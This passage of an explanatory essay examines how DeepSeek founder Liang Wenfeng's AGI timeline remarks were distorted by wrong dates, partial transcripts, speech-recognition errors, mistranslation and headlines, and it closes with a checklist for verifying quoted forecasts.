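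Wrong dates cause more trouble. Wanning Sun wrote in a 2025 opinion piece, *What does the man behind DeepSeek want*, that Liang had given two interviews, both in 2023, to an obscure Chinese blog. The second actually appeared in July 2024, and the "blog" belongs to 36Kr, a large business outlet. A reader who trusted the 2023 date and counted from the month of the first interview would put Liang's three guesses in May 2025, 2028 and 2033, instead of July 2026, 2029 and 2034. The first guess would then have been only three months away when Sun's piece appeared in February 2025.

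ChinaTalk introduces the interview as originally published "this past July". That was clear to subscribers in late 2024, but someone who finds the page in 2026 has to work out the year.

Readers may also apply a definition of AGI that the founder didn't give. Fidelity's copy of a Reuters profile uses OpenAI's definition, autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks, but Liang didn't define AGI in either interview. A reader who combined the profile with his 2024 answer would think he was forecasting that machines might outdo people at most paid work by 2026. He may have meant that, or something easier to achieve.

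Shorter articles rarely have room for the whole answer. The sentences in the table are made up, but an honest editor could shorten the answer to any of them.

| Shortened version | What it implies | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "AGI could be two years away" | Perhaps July 2026 | The longer guesses are gone |
| "AGI in two to ten years" | Some time before July 2034 | Three separate guesses have become a range with an end date |
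| "AGI will arrive within ten years" | July 2034 at the latest | "Will" has moved from the lifetime to the number |
| "AGI will arrive in our lifetime" | Some time before about 2065 | All the numbers are gone, so AGI sounds distant |

The third is the worst, because it turns one of Liang's guesses into a firm prediction.

### A "full transcript" with thirteen questions

The leaked record of May 2026 passed through more intermediaries. Momentum Works published one of the first English versions the morning after the PDF began to circulate. It is titled as a full transcript, but according to its introduction it contains selected questions and answers. It has thirteen of them and omits Liang's opening talk, which lasted about two and a half hours. English readers of this version therefore miss the example of the new employee who knows who Xiao Wang is, and the staircase on which continual learning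 comes before AI that builds its own successor.

The question about how long AGI would take is also missing, possibly for reasons unrelated to AGI. Momentum Works describes the transcript as "more sensitive in some areas". In the Chinese text on Gelonghui, the investor asked about both AGI and Chinese hardware, and Liang began his reply with Huawei's chips. He said how many chips Huawei had allotted him and that DeepSeek could buy some "不合规的卡" (non-compliant chips). An editor who wanted to omit these details would probably have cut the whole reply, including the part about AGI.

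The cut removed Liang's statement that AGI must at least be able to learn continually. In the Chinese, he also says that "我们对 AGI的定义" (our definition of AGI), or what he hopes it can do, is to help develop the next version of the model. Momentum Works translated this as a hope and left out the word "definition". It also used "Put another way" to join this answer to an earlier one about robots, although Liang was answering a different question. A careful English reader would conclude from this "full transcript" that he never said what AGI means.

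One of the investors said that researchers abroad call continual learning "recursive improvement". English speakers use that term for AI that improves its own successors, which Liang placed one step after continual learning. Momentum Works translated the investor faithfully but left out the talk, so its readers can't notice the confusion. They could take Liang's reply, that nobody has found a working method, as a comment on self-improving AI.

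### Opus, Mythos and an office

The Chinese text also contains mistakes. In it, the first investor to ask a question calls Liang 杨哥 (Yang ge, "Brother Yang"), presumably a mistranscription of the similar-sounding 梁哥 (Liang ge). Software that gets the name of the host company's founder wrong is unlikely to transcribe the names of foreign AI models reliably.

One investor asked how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between continual learning and coding agents. In the Gelonghui text, the investor says that having a coding agent catch up with "MILES", meaning reach "Office" and "MIS" level, is a fairly certain goal. Liang replies that "model Office" is a fairly certain goal but "model MIS" is only a goal.

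These are almost certainly Anthropic's models Opus and Mythos. Liang puts 模型 (model) in front of both words, and a coding agent would be catching up with another coding agent. Another investor later recalls the uncertain goal, now spelt "MILOS", and asks whether DeepSeek's next large model should be compared with "O4.7", which fits Opus 4.7. Liang also mentions a rival's larger model that the company had not made public, which fits Mythos. Beliūnas (2026) independently noted in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* that speech recognition had garbled the names of some competitors' models.

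Momentum Works printed "MILES/office level" and said in a note that MILES and MIS are DeepSeek's own framework for reinforcement learning. Even if such a framework exists, the investor can't have meant it, because he was asking about something DeepSeek had yet to catch up with.

The mistake obscures Liang's view that DeepSeek would fairly certainly match Opus, though he wasn't sure it would match Mythos. This distinction also helps explain his remark that Chinese models might replace foreign ones as early as 2026. He probably meant models of Opus's class, since he said elsewhere in the meeting that DeepSeek would need a much larger model to compete with the unreleased Mythos and might not begin training one until 2027.

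The same answer contains another likely error. Asked about continual learning, Liang begins "CoT不占资源" (CoT doesn't use resources). CoT stands for chain of thought, which the investor hadn't asked about, and the rest of the reply, on the lucky dip, makes sense only if Liang was talking about continual learning. The Momentum Works version has "CoT-style free research", so its readers can't tell that Liang was describing the search for the ability he considers the main obstacle to AGI.

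### One letter between AI and AGI

In spoken Chinese, founders usually say "AI" and "AGI" in English, and transcription software can confuse the two. Several passages in the Gelonghui text make sense only if the software confused them.

- Liang says that people define "AI" differently but that this doesn't stop DeepSeek from making AGI its goal. He must have meant that people define AGI differently.
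- He describes business demand as limited with "现在这一代 AGI、AI 技术" (the present generation of AGI, AI technology). Translated literally, this implies that AGI already exists.
- He calls AGI a step that he has to climb on the road to AGI. The step was probably "Agent", which he had just described as the current one.

These slips could distort Liang's answer about timing the most. He used the words "在 AI这个事情上" (in this matter of AI) when he forecast that Chinese models would catch up in one or two years. If a transcriber had typed "AGI" instead of "AI", or a reporter had quoted only the investor's question and the first half of the reply, Liang would appear to have predicted AGI by 2028 at the latest. His correction that this was not yet AGI rules out that reading.

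Another word can mislead even when the software translates it correctly. Liang calls his order of steps a 时间表, literally a timetable. English readers expect a timetable to include times, but his gives only an order. "Sequence" would be a better translation here, although "timeline" is also a correct dictionary translation.

That may be how Beliūnas came to promise, under his headline, "an AGI roadmap with dates attached". Liang dated only two steps, both of which AI had already reached. Beliūnas also writes of a "one-year deadline" for ending Nvidia's hold on AI software. Liang had said he thought people would see within a year that software for Chinese chips works, which is a forecast rather than a commitment. Beliūnas calls the chip numbers "on-the-record", though the host had asked investors not to pass them on.

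### What headlines added to the leak

*2037. AGI. China probably*, Dejan's blog post about the leaked recording, could lead readers to attribute the 2037 date to DeepSeek's founder, Liang. The date comes from a slide Dejan showed at a conference in Amsterdam in 2025, and he wrote that the recording had made it his base case. The post explains this at the start, but a search engine's summary might not. A 2037 forecast from Liang would be newsworthy because it is three years later than the longest of his 2024 guesses.

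ChinaTalk's essay on the meeting describes DeepSeek as framing its ambitions "on a much farther horizon". The phrase is ChinaTalk's own and means that Liang looks beyond today's chip shortage, so quoting it as his view that AGI is far away would be wrong.

OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence* reprints the opening of an article by Fred Gao, who compared Liang's thinking to Daoist philosophy. Other people published what Liang had said in private, so the title is misleading. He was replying to whatever appeared in a chat window, so any answer he gave about AGI was probably less prepared than a public statement after two years of silence would have been.

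A translation can also reverse the meaning of a headline. In *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, Liu (2026) wrote about the investor meeting for the outlet elsewhere a month before the full text leaked. The English headline on a repost describes the investment firms Sequoia and Hillhouse as "rarely absent", meaning they nearly always take part. The Chinese probably had 罕见缺席, meaning they were absent and this was unusual. Sinocism's list of DeepSeek's investors supports the second reading, since it accounts for 45 billion of the more than 50 billion yuan raised and includes neither firm.

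Early reports got the gist of the meeting right more often than the numbers. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), published on 22 May, two days after the meeting, correctly reported that Liang put AGI research ahead of commercial work. It also reported a funding round of 70 billion yuan, with Alibaba among the leading investors. The final figure was a little over 50 billion, and Alibaba isn't on the list in Sinocism. The terms may have changed after May, so the report may have been accurate when published. An early report of a date for AGI would deserve the same caution as these funding details.

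### General or general-purpose

Translators can also disagree about the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, without any of them being wrong. Its first word, tongyong (通用), means "in common use" or "for all purposes", and it applies as naturally to a spare part that fits many machines as to a mind that can learn anything.

Momentum Works translated 通用 two ways in one document. When Liang says that solving continual learning would make 通用智能 easy, the English has "general intelligence". When he says that DeepSeek should put its effort into a 通用的 Agent, the English has "general-purpose agent". The second translation is clearly right, since he was contrasting it with agents for finance and medicine. The first is doubtful because Liang may have meant embodied (具身) intelligence, meaning robots, as the discussion in the leaked record suggests. 通用 and 具身 don't sound alike, so if this is an error, it more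 likely came from the AI that tidied the text than from the speech recognition. English readers see only Liang's apparent belief that general intelligence would be easy once continual learning is solved.

The ambiguity matters most in official documents, where nobody can ask the speaker what he meant. In 2023 the Politburo called for attention to "通用人工智能发展". Translated as "the development of artificial general intelligence", the phrase suggests that China's leaders want to build a machine as capable as a person. "The development of general-purpose AI" is just as faithful, but suggests they were encouraging systems like ChatGPT, which had become famous a few months before. People's Daily later contrasted the term with specialised AI, which favours the second translation. That was the newspaper's explanation, not the Politburo's, but it is better evidence than a foreign translator's guess.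 "General artificial intelligence" keeps the ambiguity, though English readers will probably take it to mean AGI.

The surrounding words often show which meaning of 通用 is intended. It probably means "general-purpose" if the text contrasts it with 专用 (specialised) or with a single industry, and AGI if the text compares the AI with people. Yu's introduction to the 2023 interview, for example, refers to "real human-level artificial intelligence".

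When a founder says "AGI" in English, he removes this ambiguity. Waves used the English abbreviation in its 2024 question, as did the investor in the chat window in 2026, so neither of Liang's answers about timing depends on how anyone translates 通用人工智能. But the abbreviation doesn't show which definition he has in mind. An American reader who sees "AGI" in a Chinese interview will probably assume the meaning he knows from OpenAI, whereas an unfamiliar translation might have prompted him to ask what the term meant.

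### Checking a quoted horizon

Readers who know no Chinese can find most of these errors in a few minutes. One hypothetical example is the headline "DeepSeek founder expects AGI in one or two years", which someone could write using only the leaked record.

1. Find the question. Here it had two parts, how long AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up, so a number in the reply might belong to either or to neither.
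2. Find what the number measures. Liang's one or two years were for Chinese models to draw level with foreign ones. In other cases it might be a company's spending plan, the time until jobs disappear, or a blogger's own guess.
3. Read on for two or three sentences. The correction "that is not yet AGI" comes almost immediately.
4. Date the remark, not the article, and count from there. One or two years from the meeting ends in May 2028, but a reader who counted from an October article about the transcript would get October 2028.
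5. Look at the Chinese, or compare two translations. Sinocism prints the Chinese beside the English and states that the AI model Claude made the translation and that people edited it. A reader who can't read Chinese can still put one sentence through a translation program and ask whether the original has 可能 (possibly), 会 (will) or 一定 (certainly), and whether it has AI or AGI.
6. Count the sources, not the pages. Ten articles that all use one leaked PDF are one source, and an error in the PDF will appear in all of them.

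If the original is unavailable, quoting the whole answer, with its date and the question, is safer than reducing it to a single predicted year. For Liang's 2024 answer, that takes about thirty words.
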